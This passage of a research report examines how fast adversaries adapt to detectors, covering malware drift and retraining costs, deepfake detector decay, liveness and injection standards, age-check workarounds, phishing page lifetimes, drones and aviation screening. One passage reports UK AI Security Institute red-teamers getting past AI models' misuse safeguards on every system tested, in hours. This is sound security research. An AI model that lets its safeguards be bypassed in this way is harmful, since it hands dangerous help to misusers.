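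Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared compile timestamps with first-seen dates for almost 2.9 million Windows programs in EMBER2024. In the test data, only 22% of compile timestamps fell within 30 days of the first-seen date. Half the malicious files had compile timestamps more than eight and a half years before their first-seen date. A strict rule for obviously bad timestamps, such as those later than the file's arrival at VirusTotal, flagged 45% of the malicious training files and 24% of the harmless ones.

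Malware authors sometimes falsify these dates, but the figure for harmless files shows that forgery can't be the only cause of wrong dates. Some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed value so that they can rebuild an identical file later, which makes a wrong date weak evidence of malice.

Raff and Kapoor also tried to estimate the first-seen date from the rest of the file. None of their models ordered the files usefully. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The models that predicted the date directly were off by an average of about 150 to 200 days on the main test set, roughly the same error as guessing the middle of the collection period every time.

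This criticism doesn't apply to the dataset's own split, which uses first-seen dates, but it weakens studies that sort the files by compile timestamp. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) did this in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, after discarding about 10% of their samples for implausible dates. The six malware families they studied may have more reliable dates than the rest, but 10% is far below the share that Raff and Kapoor would reject across the dataset.

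A file's first-seen date shows only that the file existed by that day. Raff and Kapoor know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any public service. Both a model's training data and the "new" threats in its test can therefore be older than their dates suggest.

### How much retraining recovers

Retraining can restore much of the performance a frozen model loses, but someone has to label the new examples first. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several monthly labelling budgets for Drebin over their 24-month test. They cite an estimate that an average company can manually examine 80 files a day.

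| Apps labelled over 24 months | Working days at 80 a day | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.80 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 |

The researchers labelled only the tenth of the apps whose classifications were least certain, and this achieved almost as much as labelling all of them. Even with every app labelled and monthly retraining, Drebin never regained the 0.91 it scored on the random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the paper, warns that retrained classifiers may still perform unevenly over time.

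Newer work finds similar returns. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct decisions, to train a detector on Android apps from 2021, then tested it on apps from the following two years. The frozen model had an AUT of 0.61. This rose to 0.72 with 50 new labels a month and 0.77 with 400, so the first 50 labels added about twice as much as the next 350. Letting the model also set aside 400 uncertain apps a month for people to inspect raised the score to 0.86. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that carefully selecting which files to label, combined with training methods that also learn from unlabelled files, can match full retraining on Android and Windows while cutting labelling costs by up to 90%.

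Another way to save effort is to retrain only when the data have changed. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) divided each of five Android malware families into batches of 50 samples in date order. They grouped the samples in neighbouring batches by similarity, measured how cleanly the groups separated, and retrained only when that measure changed suddenly. Compared with retraining on every batch, this reduced the number of trained models by about 39%, from 423 to 256, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

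Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, extended the comparison in August 2026. For a small neural network, using the same kind of trigger, they found:

| Retraining schedule | Average accuracy | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | One |
| Every batch | 96.7% | One per batch |
| When the trigger detects drift | 94.8% | Over 58% fewer than one per batch |

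These figures probably make retraining look more effective than it would be in practice. Both studies tested whether models could tell one malware family from another, which is easier and less useful than telling malware from harmless software. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned their models on the test data because they had too few samples to do otherwise, and they describe their results as an upper bound. The savings can't be converted into months between updates, because a batch of 50 samples doesn't correspond to a fixed period of time.

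Above all, both studies assume that correct labels are available as soon as retraining starts. Although the trigger works without labels, training the new model requires them. Joyce and colleagues checked each file again at least 90 days after it first appeared, and accepted it as harmless only if a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance still found nothing. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year. Analysts can label a small number of files sooner, but a developer who waits 90 days for labels always trains on threats that are at least three months old, even when retraining every month. First labels are also most likely to be wrong for evasive files.

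For a certified detector, that wait comes before the testing starts. Every retraining also produces a new version, and even with a saving of 39% there are many versions. For one family in Mishra and Stamp's study, Airpush, the trigger still led to 96 models over about eight years, about one a month. By comparison, ECAC's list has only ten versions of the detection algorithm for the Analogic baggage scanner, over about three and a half years.

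### Separating evasion from ordinary change

Time-ordered tests measure how fast a frozen model decays, whatever the reason. Kalný and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in malware: its writers fix faults and add functions, the compilers and software libraries they use change, and some writers deliberately disguise their programs. All three can make a file look unfamiliar to an old model, but only the last is adversarial adaptation.

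Some evidence suggests that changes in harmless software matter less than changes in malware. Chow and colleagues, whose work Kalný and colleagues cite, traced the drift in an Android dataset to particular groups of apps and found that harmless ones contributed very little. The low false alarm rates in LAMDA also support this. This narrows the cause to the malware, but it doesn't show that the malware changed to evade detectors. A new family that steals passwords in a new way would also look unfamiliar, even if its author had never thought about detectors.

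Another limitation of a frozen research model is that malware authors never had to evade it. Haque and colleagues trained their model years after 2017, on data from 2013 and 2014, so nobody changed an app in 2017 to defeat it. Malware authors were responding to commercial products, which may look for some of the same signs. LAMDA's curve therefore does not measure how long they take to adapt to a detector. A model in use could decay faster because people would be working against it directly, or more slowly if few of them cared about it.

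To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare detectors that face the same ordinary change. A company could train two detectors of similar quality that rely on different features, deploy one at random, and keep the other secret. New compilers and new kinds of malware would affect both, but adversaries could respond only to the deployed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deployed detector's detection rate fell from 95% to 70% in a year and the secret one's from 94% to 85%. The deployed detector lost 25 percentage points and the secret one 9, so the 16-point difference would estimate the loss to adaptation. One pair would not be enough, because the two detectors might have aged differently anyway, but choosing at random across many pairs would average out such differences.

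A staggered launch could serve the same purpose. If one app store introduced a detector in March and a similar store waited until September, researchers could compare how malware changed in the two stores during those six months. The comparison would understate adaptation if the same authors supplied both stores and changed their apps everywhere at once.

Analysts could also follow individual families and record the purpose of each change, but this takes skilled work and the intent is often unclear from the code. LAMDA offers few families for such a study because only ten appear in every year it covers up to 2024. Most of those ten kept fairly stable features, while a few changed abruptly.

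Experiments with attackers who respond to one particular detector avoid the problem by holding everything else constant. In the field, researchers would need to know which detector was in use, where, and from what date. Public malware archives record when a file appeared, but not which detectors its author faced at the time.

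## Experiments in which the attacker responds to the detector

An experimenter can measure how quickly people can adapt to a detector by giving it to someone and timing their attempts to get past it. Security researchers call this person an adaptive attacker and the exercise an adaptive test.

### What an adaptive test measures

In a fixed test, the laboratory collects the threats beforehand, runs them through the detector and counts the misses. In an adaptive test, the tester submits an attempt, sees the detector's output and revises the attempt until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The budget may be set in hours, money or queries (items submitted to the detector). An adaptive test produces a measure of effort, such as 20 hours of expert work, as well as a detection rate.

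Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging machine-learning systems by their "work factor", a term from a 1975 paper on computer security for the resources an attacker needs. They point to several defences that scored well on fixed benchmarks but failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked. A good score on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a high work factor.

Effort is the closest laboratory measure of adaptation time, but its average should also account for testers who fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten testers have 40 hours each. Six succeed, after 20 hours on average, and the other four run out of time, having spent 160 hours in total. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, as the average-detection formula assumed for months, the best estimate of the average time to success is the total hours divided by the number of successes, (120 +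 160)/6, or about 47 hours. Reporting only the successful testers' times would understate the effort needed to beat the detector by more than half.

If all ten testers failed after a combined 400 hours, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence only that beating the detector takes more than about 133 hours on average.

### Deepfake detectors on newer fakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI. Most published tests of deepfake detectors use a fixed set of newer fakes. They measure how much detection falls when the fakes change, but not how much effort the change took. They usually report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

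For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, and covered 88 websites and 52 languages. Nine open-source detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets used in their original publications, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the three video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a near-perfect detector that loses half its AUC can no longer tell fakes from genuine items.

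They also tested 22 commercial models. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers partly relied on commercial detectors to label recordings they could not trace.

The detectors' age explains only part of these falls. People tended to submit items they could not judge, so the collection is harder than an average sample of 2024's deepfakes. One comparison isolates the effect of newer technology. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other clips. After the researchers retrained these detectors on part of the collection, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

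In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on the first edition of DeepSpeak, a dataset of people talking to webcams. It flagged 98.7% of that edition's fakes but only 64.2% of those in the second. The second edition contained a different kind of fake as well as newer ones. About half of its test fakes were "avatar" videos, which animate a single photograph, and the first edition had none. The researchers' explanation, six months of progress in deepfake technology, is therefore too simple. The gap between the editions was also eight months, since the first appeared in August 2024 and the second dates from April 2025, and one of the face-swapping tools in the second was published in 2020.

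The detector's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.902, a much smaller drop than in its detection rate. The detector still tended to score fakes above genuine videos, but many fakes now scored below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would probably have caught some of them.

In the most recent of these tests, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) mixed 271 real clips with 2,420 fakes of people speaking in public, made with seven video generators that companies released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine detectors tested had been trained on a face-swap dataset from 2019. They had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on another set of face swaps and talking faces, published in 2025. On the new clips, the best AUC was 0.70, and several detectors were close to guessing. People did little better. Volunteers who watched the clips without sound recognised 52.6% of the fakes, so a human check would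 be a poor substitute for the software.

The table shows one video detector from each study. The last column gives the AUC on newer fakes after the researchers trained the detector on some of them.

| Study and detector | Older fakes | Newer fakes | Newer fakes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Richings and colleagues, ResNet-RNN | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.998 |
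| Shykula and colleagues, GenD-PE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Only Richings and colleagues found almost complete recovery, and their new training data included every tool used to make the test fakes. Chandra and colleagues trained on 60% of their collection and tested on the rest, so even their partial recovery was measured on fakes from the same year as the training data.

Shykula and colleagues trained on clips from a single generator and tested on all seven, using two of their three types of scene. This is closer to the situation of a developer who has examples of one new threat and must prepare for others. The benefit depended heavily on which generator they trained on. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised the AUC on another company's generator, Grok Imagine, from 0.67 to 0.97, but did not improve it on a third, Kling. Training on LTX clips lowered the average AUC to 0.72, so an update meant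 to improve a detector can make it worse.

Updates also need data and computing time. Richings and colleagues found that training a new model worked best once they had videos of about 100 different people, but adjusting the old model worked better when they had only a few dozen examples of the new fakes. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which developers retrain on the whole history of generators each time four new ones arrive. This is effective, but it takes a lot of computing time because the history keeps growing.

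### Failure without an attacker

None of these studies shows that anyone designed a generator to defeat the detectors. Companies compete to make realistic video, and more realistic video may lack the flaws that an older detector learned to recognise. A fraudster who switches to a new generator for its picture quality can therefore get past the detector as well.

For this kind of failure, adaptation time depends more on product releases than on adversaries' effort. Every user of a new generator gains the same advantage on the day it comes out, and DF26 alone includes seven generators released within nine months. Making attacks take more work, for example by limiting repeated attempts, does not slow this adaptation.

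It is less clear whether detectors decay at a regular rate. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) estimates that a frozen detector keeps 54% of its remaining advantage over guessing with each step forward in time. After three steps it would have about 16% of its original advantage, so an initial AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.55. But the steps follow the release dates of datasets, so the estimate can't be converted into months.

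*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined how far one detector's confidence could be trusted on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Newer generators were somewhat harder to detect, but release date had no significant relationship with the reliability of the confidence scores once the analysis accounted for how well the detector handled each generator. With only 21 generators, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Because the analysis controlled for detection performance, the result also doesn't show that detectors stay competent over time. DF26 is consistent with the CDTS finding, since detectors trained on face swaps from 2019 still did fairly well on face swaps in a 2025 dataset but failed on a different kind of fake. Retesting detectors whenever a new type of generator becomes popular would suit this pattern better than a fixed expiry date.

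Progress on the usual benchmarks does not mean that detectors are catching up. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) argues that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching gain on the deepfakes people encounter, and that some benchmarks reward shortcuts. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, government and industry on political deepfakes from social media, and most struggled. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes examples made with deliberate attacks and describes plans to add new generators periodically, but it advises buyers not to use the benchmark to judge commercial products.

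### A contest that pays for successful fakes

BitMind builds deliberate attacks into the development of its deepfake detectors through an open online contest, which its employees Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. Some participants submit fakes and earn more when the current detectors miss them. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one in each round wins the whole prize. The organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. BitMind then builds on the winning detectors and freezes a version for its customers.

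To see whether this keeps the product current, Miyachi and Uys tested three frozen versions on the same collection of recent fakes.

| Version frozen in | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Unlike the November version, the later versions had been trained on fakes from the same generators, though not on the test items themselves. Their lead therefore shows the value of recent examples, although the versions may also have differed in design. It doesn't show that the April version would do better on generators that nobody had yet seen.

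A second test ran the April version on fakes that participants produced for the contest between late June and 8 July 2026, more than two months after the company froze that version. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, and these rates changed little from week to week. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in detection, but the participants were trying to beat the detectors then in the contest, which may not have included the April version. The test also contained no genuine items, so it could not measure false alarms.

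False alarms matter a lot for this product. On the videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial result from 2024. But when Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that only 1% of genuine videos raised an alarm, it caught 24% of the fakes. On images it caught 58%. A product with a respectable AUC can therefore still fail a detection standard. The comparison with 2024 also favors the April version, because its developers had over a year of newer examples to learn from. Miyachi and Uys were evaluating their own company's product and, to their credit, published the weak results too.

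The contest comes closer to an adaptive test than a fixed benchmark does, because participants are rewarded for finding what the detectors miss. To measure adaptation time, the organisers would have to record how many hours and attempts each participant needed to beat a particular version of a detector.

### Liveness checks and injected video

Banks and other services often check a new customer's identity by asking for a video of their face. A liveness check is software that decides whether a live person is in front of the camera. Unlike most deepfake detectors, these products have an established international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers presentation attacks, in which someone holds something such as a photograph or a mask up to the camera.

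In such a test, the laboratory makes several kinds of artefact and presents each kind to the camera many times, alternating with genuine users. It reports the share of genuine users that the software rejects and the share of attacks that it accepts. It gives the attack figure separately for each kind of artefact, because an average could hide a weakness to one kind. Laboratories group the attacks into levels. Testers may have only hours and cheap materials to prepare an artefact at the lowest level, while higher levels allow days, more skill and more money. The test is partly adaptive because testers can improve an artefact during this preparation, before they start counting attempts. The standard defines how to measure the error rates but leaves the number of attempts and the pass mark to each certification scheme.

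If a laboratory presents one kind of mask 150 times without a success, it can say with 95% confidence that such masks succeed less than 2% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for certification trials.

A bank cannot use such a result to judge how well a product resists injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false data directly into the system, as ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* explains. A product could reject every mask in the laboratory and still accept an injected video, because a test with physical objects doesn't cover data that bypasses the camera. The two kinds of attack also require different expertise. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had to form a joint group from its biometrics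 and information-security committees.

The European standards body CEN acted first, publishing the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). It does not cover presentation attacks, which fall under the older standard, so a product needs both tests to cover both threats. ISO is using the European text as the starting point for its own standard, ISO/IEC 25456.

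| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics study injection attacks |
| November 2024 | CEN publishes CEN/TS 18099 |
| December 2024 | ISO committee members finish voting to start an international standard |
| April 2025 | ISO's working group circulates a first draft |
| June 2026 | The laboratory iBeta begins offering injection tests |
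| 2027 | Planned publication of the ISO standard |

ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed the project as a working draft in June 2026. The following month, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the standard would probably grade attacks by how complex they are and how hard they are to detect. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta tests up to Level 3 and will offer tests against the ISO standard once it is published.

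European experts studied the threat for about three years before there was a European standard, and will have waited about six years for an international one if ISO keeps to its plan. Vendors could improve their products in the meantime, but buyers had no common test to check the improvements. The certification lag here came mainly from the time taken to write the standard, before any product could enter a laboratory's queue.

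The most useful experiment would be to run products that already hold a presentation-attack certificate through an injection test and publish every result. Public evidence of this kind is hard to find, partly because laboratories generally announce passes and keep failures confidential. Miyachi and Uys cite the nearest substitute, a benchmark of open-source research detectors by the identity-verification company Sumsub, in which fewer than half had an AUC above 0.60 on modern face swaps. Those detectors were not certified, and commercial liveness checks may do better because they can use more information than the picture alone.

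### From a tester's hours to an adversary's months

Adaptive tests of AI models do report the attacker's effort. Developers use safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests, to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that experts needed 40 times as long to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a general way past the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported about six hours for OpenAI's newest model, but that figure was for hacking advice, so it doesn't extend the biological results. The institute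 got past the safeguards on every system it tested, and the time needed has risen only for some models and some kinds of request.

Several hours is very short compared with any certification process, but an expert's working time is not the same as the time adversaries take to adapt. The institute's testers are professionals who can reuse what they learned from earlier models. Most people who want to misuse a model have to learn as they go, so the institute's times may make adversaries look too fast. The times may also underestimate adversaries, because a criminal who expects a large profit may carry on for months after a paid tester's budget would have run out, and many others may be trying at the same time.

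The number of people searching can matter more than their skill. In the earlier example, the detector took an average of 47 hours to beat. A full-time tester would need about six working days, and someone working two hours a week would need more than five months. If fifty such part-time testers searched separately and shared what they found, the first success would come after about three days on average. The same laboratory result can therefore correspond to an adaptation time of days or months, depending on who is searching and whether they share their findings.

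Laboratories may also give testers information that real adversaries lack. A tester who sees the detector's score after each attempt can tell whether a change helped, even if the detector still raised an alarm. Most adversaries learn only whether they got through. This difference is smallest for software that an adversary can buy and try in private, and much larger for an airport scanner, where each attempt requires a trip and a failure may end in arrest. A laboratory could measure how much the scores help by showing them to half its testers and only the final decision to the other half, with the same time limit for both.

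## Field records of how quickly adversaries respond

Adaptation time is hard to measure in the field because companies rarely announce when they switch on a new detector, and most people who evade one don't say so publicly. The age checks that websites introduced in the UK in 2025 are an exception, because a law set the starting date and users posted on social media about getting past the checks.

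### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required many online services to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. One popular method is facial age estimation, in which a model estimates a user's age from a picture of their face. The model has to flag children posing as adults, and a false alarm occurs when it turns away an adult.

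*Kids are foiling age-checks online* (Cuthbertson) reports that people had found a workaround by 10am that day. *Users claim Discord's age verification test can be tricked* (PinkNews, 2025) describes a viral post from the same day, and Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reports that a journalist who repeated the method got past the checks on two services within seconds. If the services switched on their checks that morning, people took at most ten hours to get around them. Any service that switched them on before the legal deadline gave people longer to experiment. Information Age credits the discovery to a game developer, presumably an adult, whom the checks were not meant to stop.

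The fault may have been in how the services set up the checks rather than in the models. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the vendors' trade body, told Ofcom that such attacks typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened key safeguards (Ofcom, *Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Vendors have a reason to blame their customers, but Ofcom's own review found that some services using facial age estimation had no liveness detection. A certificate for the full product would be a poor guide to how it performs without liveness detection.

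A working method can exist for a long time without many people using it. Persona, one of the vendors, told The Verge that it had blocked well over 99% of these attempts. This is the company's own figure, but it is compatible with the reports of easy success. AVPA's members completed an estimated 5.7 million age checks on the first day, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA says OSA launch successful, but regulation, deployments need refining*. If 1% of those checks had been attempts to use the workaround, and 1% of those attempts had succeeded, there would have been about 570 successes. That would be enough for a viral story, even with more than 56,000 attempts blocked.

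Surveys give some idea of how far circumvention had spread a year later. Ofcom found that 16% of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round strong age checks and 5% said they had done so in the previous 12 months, though it warns that children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher. The figure was much higher in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, which found that 39% of those aged 11 to 17 had got round an age check at least once and another 14% had tried and failed.

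Most of the difference probably comes from what the surveys counted. BMG Research included tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, and most of the circumvention it recorded involved these simple checks, which use no detection model. AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report* makes a similar objection to a survey by the online safety organisation Internet Matters. Euronews (2026) reported that 46% of children in that survey thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult. AVPA points out that the most common method was giving a false date of birth, which 13% of children mentioned. The association has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that such cases don't count against facial age estimation.

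Many people avoided the checks instead of beating them. BMG Research found that 53% of children had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one. Ofcom found no age checks on almost half of the pornography services that children visited. It also estimates that daily users of virtual private networks (VPNs), which some people use to avoid national rules, rose from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million, but it cannot tell how many of the new users are children. The trend also depends on who supplied the data. An older series quoted by BMG Research showed a temporary rise to about 1.5 million, then a fall to 900,000 by November. The detector never checks people who go elsewhere, so its detection rate can stay the same while it protects fewer children.

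### Australia's under-16 rule

In December 2025 Australia began requiring ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed adolescents just before the rule took effect and again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms. This does not necessarily mean that large numbers of them evaded age checks within three months.

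The details of the survey do not support that reading. Most of these children were still using their own accounts. Fake accounts were much less common, at 15% to 19%. Only two-thirds of the account holders had faced any age check. The most common check asked for their age, and between 13% and 27%, depending on the platform, had been asked for a picture. AVPA's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that the platforms had barely switched on their checks. The vendors have an interest in selling more checks, but the study's figures largely support this claim.

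The study also does not show that the rule had no effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. Barnes and colleagues found no clear break in use at the age limit, but they had planned their sample of about 450 to detect a difference of 45 percentage points. With 408 children at follow-up, they could easily have missed a smaller difference.

### Phishing pages

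A phishing page imitates a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Web browsers compare the addresses people visit with lists of known phishing pages and warn about any match. Once an address is listed, the people behind the page can abandon it and open another without studying each new version of the defence. Because this response is already part of how they work, researchers measure how long pages last rather than how long adversaries take to adapt.

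The best-known measurement is *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which used a large financial company's traffic records to follow 4.8 million visits by potential victims to phishing pages that imitated the company between October 2018 and September 2019. On average, 21 hours passed between a campaign's first victim and its last. Security organisations detected the attack about nine hours after the first victim, and about 38% of the victims' visits came after that. Browser warnings took another seven hours after detection to reach their peak, when the average campaign was about three-quarters over.

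These averages include a small number of far more damaging attacks. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of the victims, and some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months. Responding a few hours sooner would have made little difference to those long campaigns, because the defenders' main failure was not stopping them in the months that followed.

More recently, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour over five months for *7 Days Later*. Half the pages were offline within 5.5 hours, but some lasted for weeks, which raised the average to 54 hours. Pages that imitated the US Postal Service had a median life of under two hours. Google's Safe Browsing list, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, caught only 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of four and a half days. In one campaign aimed at Instagram users, the attackers changed addresses nine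 times in 24 hours.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a very different number, a median of 42.4 days between a phishing domain's registration and its detection. That period may include weeks before the owner put the domain to use. Oest and colleagues start counting later, from the first victim's visit, and Lee and colleagues start when an address appears in a feed that security companies share, by which time somebody has already found it. The samples also differ. Oest and colleagues could see only pages that loaded material from the company they imitated or sent victims back to its site, about 39% of the known web hosts targeting that brand.

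Even a week-long approval process would be useless for a list of phishing page addresses. A model that recognises phishing pages by their content might stay effective much longer, because attackers often build new pages with the same ready-made kits. How long a page stays online therefore shows how fast an address list goes out of date, but it is a poor estimate of how long a content model would remain effective.

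Response times for bank and payment fraud are harder to find because the banks hold the records. Oest and colleagues report that at least 7.4% of visitors to phishing sites later suffered a fraudulent transaction, but they don't disclose how many transactions they examined. An outsider would also need to know when a bank introduced a new control to measure how quickly fraudsters adapted to it, and publishing that date could help them.

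### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both keep changing their drones and the systems that find and stop them. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that each side was producing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle was typically a few months and sometimes a few weeks. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) reports that development that would normally take years has taken weeks or even days across Ukrainian defence, government and industry.

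These are the judgements of people who follow the war closely, not counts of dated cases. They also cover every kind of countermeasure, including those that stop a drone without helping to detect it. An old detector may still work on a new drone, so the two-week cycle does not measure the useful life of a detection model.

Defenders can also catch up. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute. One type of guided rocket hit its target nearly 70% of the time in 2022. That rate fell to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences adapted. These figures measure hits, so they combine detection with everything that happens afterwards. Because they are annual, they would also hide any advantage that one side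 gained and lost within a year.

### Explosives in aviation

Aviation threats appear to change much more slowly. The shift from military to homemade explosives that GAO describes began in the early 2000s, and no record links it to the introduction of a particular scanner. According to the same audit, US intelligence agencies confirmed in March 2017 that terrorist organisations could hide explosives in laptops and other electronic devices, but the groups may have had this ability for some time before then.

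Attempted attacks are too rare to support a statistical estimate of how quickly attackers respond. TSA reported in 2019 that it screened about 2.8 million passengers and 6.5 million bags a day, and almost none of them were connected to terrorism. If attackers tried a new method once every two years (an invented figure), researchers would need 20 years to observe ten responses, and the scanners would have changed by then.

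Some evidence suggests that adversaries are adapting faster. TSA's 2015 guidance called for a yearly assessment of emerging threats, but a senior official told GAO that the agency had stopped the yearly assessments because threats were appearing more often and it now processed intelligence continuously. Terrorists may have been adapting faster, or the agencies may have become better at noticing what terrorists did.

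### Response times compared

| Field | Clock starts | Time | What was measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK age checks | Legal duty begins, 25 July 2025 | By 10am the same day | First reported workaround | Cuthbertson |
| Phishing, 2018–2019 | First victim's visit | 21 hours on average | Time to the last victim's visit | Oest and colleagues |
| Phishing, reported in 2025 | Address appears in a shared feed | 5.5 hours (median) | Time until the page is offline | Lee and colleagues |
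| Phishing domains, reported in 2025 | Domain registered | 42.4 days (median) | Time until detection | *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* |
| Drones in Ukraine | Previous drone or defence appears | Two weeks to three months | Expert estimate of the renewal cycle | CEPA |
| Rockets against Russian air defences | 2022 | One to three years | Fall in the share of hits, as the defender adapted | Militarnyi |
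| Explosives in aviation | No recorded date | Probably years | Change in terrorists' preferred explosives | GAO |

Only the figure for UK age checks measures the time from a detector's deployment to a working bypass. The others are useful for judging whether adversaries in a field adapt in hours, months or years, but they aren't suitable values for A, the mean adaptation time, in the average-detection formula.

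Publicity also distorts the record, because a detector that is beaten on its first day makes the news and one that holds for a year usually doesn't. Companies that sell new protection benefit from alarming examples, whereas vendors whose products are already in use have the opposite incentive, as AVPA's replies to the British and Australian surveys illustrate. Some of the timelines in circulation are hypothetical and so aren't evidence. Biometric Update's *If AI changes identity fraud every month*, for example, describes an imagined product that passes its evaluation in January and faces a new kind of attack in each of the next three months. The record may also omit the most serious evasions.

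Even an accurate date for the first bypass only partly measures the damage, which also depends on how many adversaries use it. Suppose a detector flags 95% of threats until someone finds a method that always defeats it. The overall detection rate falls to about 90% if 5% of adversaries use the method, and to about 48% if half do. A regulator would learn more from the date when detection dropped below the required minimum. In the UK, the first bypass took hours, but a year later only 5% of teenagers reported getting round a strong check. The share among those who had tried must be higher, and Ofcom considers its evidence too limited to establish how common circumvention is.

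### What sets the speed

Much of the difference between fields comes from how often adversaries can try. If a detector stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the first success takes 100 attempts on average. That is less than two hours for someone who can try once a minute, and a century if all the world's adversaries together make one attempt a year. Real adversaries learn from failure and prepare between attempts, so a century is a large overestimate, but the detector would still last far longer when attempts are rare.

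Trying to pass an age check takes a few seconds, and replacing a phishing page takes little more. Oest and colleagues describe ready-made kits that let people without technical knowledge set up a page, often on someone else's server. When a drone flight fails, the army loses a drone, which it can accept many times during a war. An attack on an aircraft needs materials, a willing person and months of secrecy, and a failed attempt may use up all three.

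Adversaries need feedback to learn from failure. Someone trying to fool an age check learns within seconds whether the attempt has worked, and a phisher can see whether passwords are still arriving. Drone crews often watch the flight on video, so they know roughly when and where it ended, although a new design may then take weeks to build and deliver. When security staff stop someone at an airport, the accomplices may learn only that the attempt failed, not whether a scanner, a suspicious officer or an informer was responsible, and so have little idea what to change.

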